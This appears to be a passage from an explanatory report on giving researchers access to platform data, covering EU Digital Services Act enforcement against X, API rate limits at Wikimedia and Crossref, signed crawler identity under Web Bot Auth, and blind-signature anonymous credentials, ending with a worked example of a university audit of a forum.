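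In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because X had barred researchers from its public data, according to a Japanese summary, 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう's *EUがXにDSA史上初の制裁金1億2000万ユーロを科した*. On 15 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix the problems, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026). X has six months to carry out the plan, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026), so the deadline falls in mid-January 2027. X is also challenging the fine in court, and the US government says it will join the case, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

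The results so far are disappointing. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) cites evaluations showing that platforms delayed or refused requests even for public data. A researcher whose application for non-public data failed described the experience in DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). In WIRED's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*, the researcher Adriana Iamnitchi described failing to get TikTok data about Romania's annulled 2024 presidential election. She thought the data might have let her team identify who created and profited from content promoting the candidate Călin Georgescu. These accounts come from people who were refused, and no one seems to have published the overall approval rate.

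Article 40 became more relevant to AI in August 2026, when, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*, the Commission added Reddit to the list of very large platforms and ChatGPT to the list of search engines. Newly listed services have four months to comply, so their duties are only now taking effect. The public-data route may give little insight into ChatGPT because most conversations are private. Through the other route, a researcher could request, for example, records of which news sites ChatGPT sends people to before an election. It is less clear whether the law covers chats that involve no search, since Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT qualified through its search functions.

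### Limiting the load first

A site whose main problem is overloaded servers can limit the requests that use the most computing power without trying to block every program. The North Carolina library challenges people only when they filter a catalogue search, at most once a day, and leaves individual records open. Crossref, which runs a large index of academic papers, has set different limits for different types of request since July 2026. It expects the change, described in *Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability* (2026), to affect only a few users who send many complex requests from several addresses.

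Wikimedia began limiting its data interfaces in March 2026, when it could not identify who sent about a third of requests. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026) sets low limits for anonymous programs and higher ones for those that identify themselves, and exempts community-approved bots. On the Wikitech-l mailing list (2026), a volunteer worried that someone planning a small analysis might ask, "Will it be easier to just not do this task?" Wikimedia replied that the ordinary limits should be enough for most tools and that others could ask for an exemption.

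Sites can also offer their data as one large download. A Wikipedia editor who commented on the article by Mueller and colleagues noted that there had been no public bulk copy of Wikimedia's images for over a decade, so even a considerate developer had to request them one by one. Mueller replied that companies tend to use the same scraper everywhere and also scrape material that is available in bulk. A bulk download may therefore do little to stop AI companies from scraping, but it would let auditors get the data without passing a bot check.

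### Signed crawler identity

Web Bot Auth lets a crawler prove which operator it belongs to. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the September draft for the IETF, the internet standards body. The operator creates two linked keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own website. The crawler signs each request with the private key and includes the location of the public key. The site being crawled fetches the public key and checks the signature. It can then allow, limit or block that operator even if the crawler changes its internet address.

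An impostor can't sign requests under another operator's name without that operator's private key. Someone who intercepts a signed request may be able to reuse it for a while, so Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. A valid signature doesn't show that the operator is honest or has permission to visit. Unsigned visitors may be people or well-intentioned bots, and the draft gives sites no grounds for treating them worse.

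Anyone with a website can publish a key, so nobody has to issue the identity. In practice, whoever decides which keys to trust holds the power. According to the online guide *web-bot-auth*, Cloudflare and Amazon's cloud service already check signatures. Cloudflare accounts for 40% of the address records that Gundelach and colleagues could match to a provider across a million popular sites. If Cloudflare trusted OpenAI's crawler by default but not a small laboratory's, the laboratory would have to persuade thousands of sites one at a time.

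Signing also reveals to the site that an audit is under way. The site could then show the auditor cleaner recommendations than its customers get, so signed identity works much better for collecting public pages than for testing what ordinary users see.

### Proving a right of access without a name

An anonymous credential is a digital ticket that proves its holder has permission without revealing who the holder is. The IETF published a standard for one such system, Privacy Pass, in 2024. Web Bot Auth does not include anonymous access, so a site would have to support anonymous access separately.

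One method uses a blind signature. The issuer, perhaps a university, has a public key made up of two numbers, *N* and *e*, and a secret number *d*. In simplified form, with all calculations keeping only the remainder after division by *N*, it works like this:

1. The researcher proves their identity to the issuer and chooses two random numbers, a serial number *m* and a disguise *r*.
2. The researcher sends *m* × *rᵉ*, which hides *m*.
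3. The issuer signs it by raising it to the power *d*. The keys are built so that this gives *mᵈ* × *r*.
4. The researcher divides by *r* and is left with *mᵈ*, a valid signature on a number the issuer has never seen.
5. The site raises *mᵈ* to the power *e*, gets *m*, and knows that the ticket is genuine. It records *m* so that nobody can use the ticket twice.

Even if the site and the issuer compare their records, the ticket does not connect the visit to the researcher, but other details might. If the issuer has approved only four people, a guess would be right one time in four, and the researcher's internet address may identify them immediately.

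The site also can't ban one dishonest researcher by name, but the issuer can limit the damage by restricting how many tickets each researcher gets. If each ticket opens 100 pages and each researcher gets 50 tickets a month, no researcher can collect more than 5,000 pages a month.

A ticket marked "auditor" would still let a platform treat auditors differently. To avoid this, issuers could give the same tickets to other people with legitimate reasons to use automated tools, such as librarians and developers of software for blind people. The platform would then learn only that the visitor is allowed to open a certain number of pages.

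Universities, library associations, press organisations and national regulators could all issue tickets. If only universities did, most journalists and independent researchers would be left out, and if only governments did, people investigating a government's own use of AI would have to ask that government for tickets. A site should therefore accept several issuers and publish its conditions for adding another. A researcher in a country without a recognised issuer should be able to apply to one abroad, as with verified access to AI models.

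### One audit with a signed crawler

Suppose three researchers at a Polish university want to study complaints about AI companion apps, which are chatbots designed to act as friends or partners. They need 60,000 posts from a forum that blocks automated browsers. The posts are public and the researchers don't mind giving their names, so a signed crawler is a good choice.

1. The university creates the keys and publishes the public one on its website. Next to it, the researchers put a description of the project, a contact address and the speed at which the crawler will work. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) proposes a standard format for this.
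2. They ask the forum for permission to copy the 60,000 posts at one request every two seconds, which will take about 33 hours. They also explain how they will protect the users' names.
3. The forum agrees, adds the university's key location to its list of approved crawlers and sets a limit of 2,000 requests an hour. It confirms that critical findings are not a reason to end access.
4. The crawler sends its first signed request. The forum fetches the public key, checks the signature and shows the page without a CAPTCHA. It keeps a copy of the key so that it can check later requests faster.
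5. If the crawler goes too fast, the forum returns an error that says so. The crawler slows down and records the missed page so that it can try again.

Before publishing, the researchers ask volunteers to open 300 randomly chosen posts in ordinary browsers at home and compare them with the crawler's copies. If the forum had altered 1% of the pages for the crawler, this check would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. The researchers also publish the number of pages they failed to get, so readers can calculate the possible error.

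If someone steals the private key, the university replaces the matching public key on its website. The forum might keep accepting the stolen key until it refreshes its copy of the public key, perhaps a day later, but its hourly limit would hold the thief to 48,000 pages in that time.

If the forum refuses the original request, it should give a reason the researchers can act on, such as a speed its servers can't handle, and have someone outside the team that sells its data review any appeal. If it still refuses, the researchers can ask for the public posts under Article 40, provided the forum is large enough and the study concerns a systemic risk in the EU. They would have no such right with a smaller forum, and would have to rely on volunteers or choose another site.
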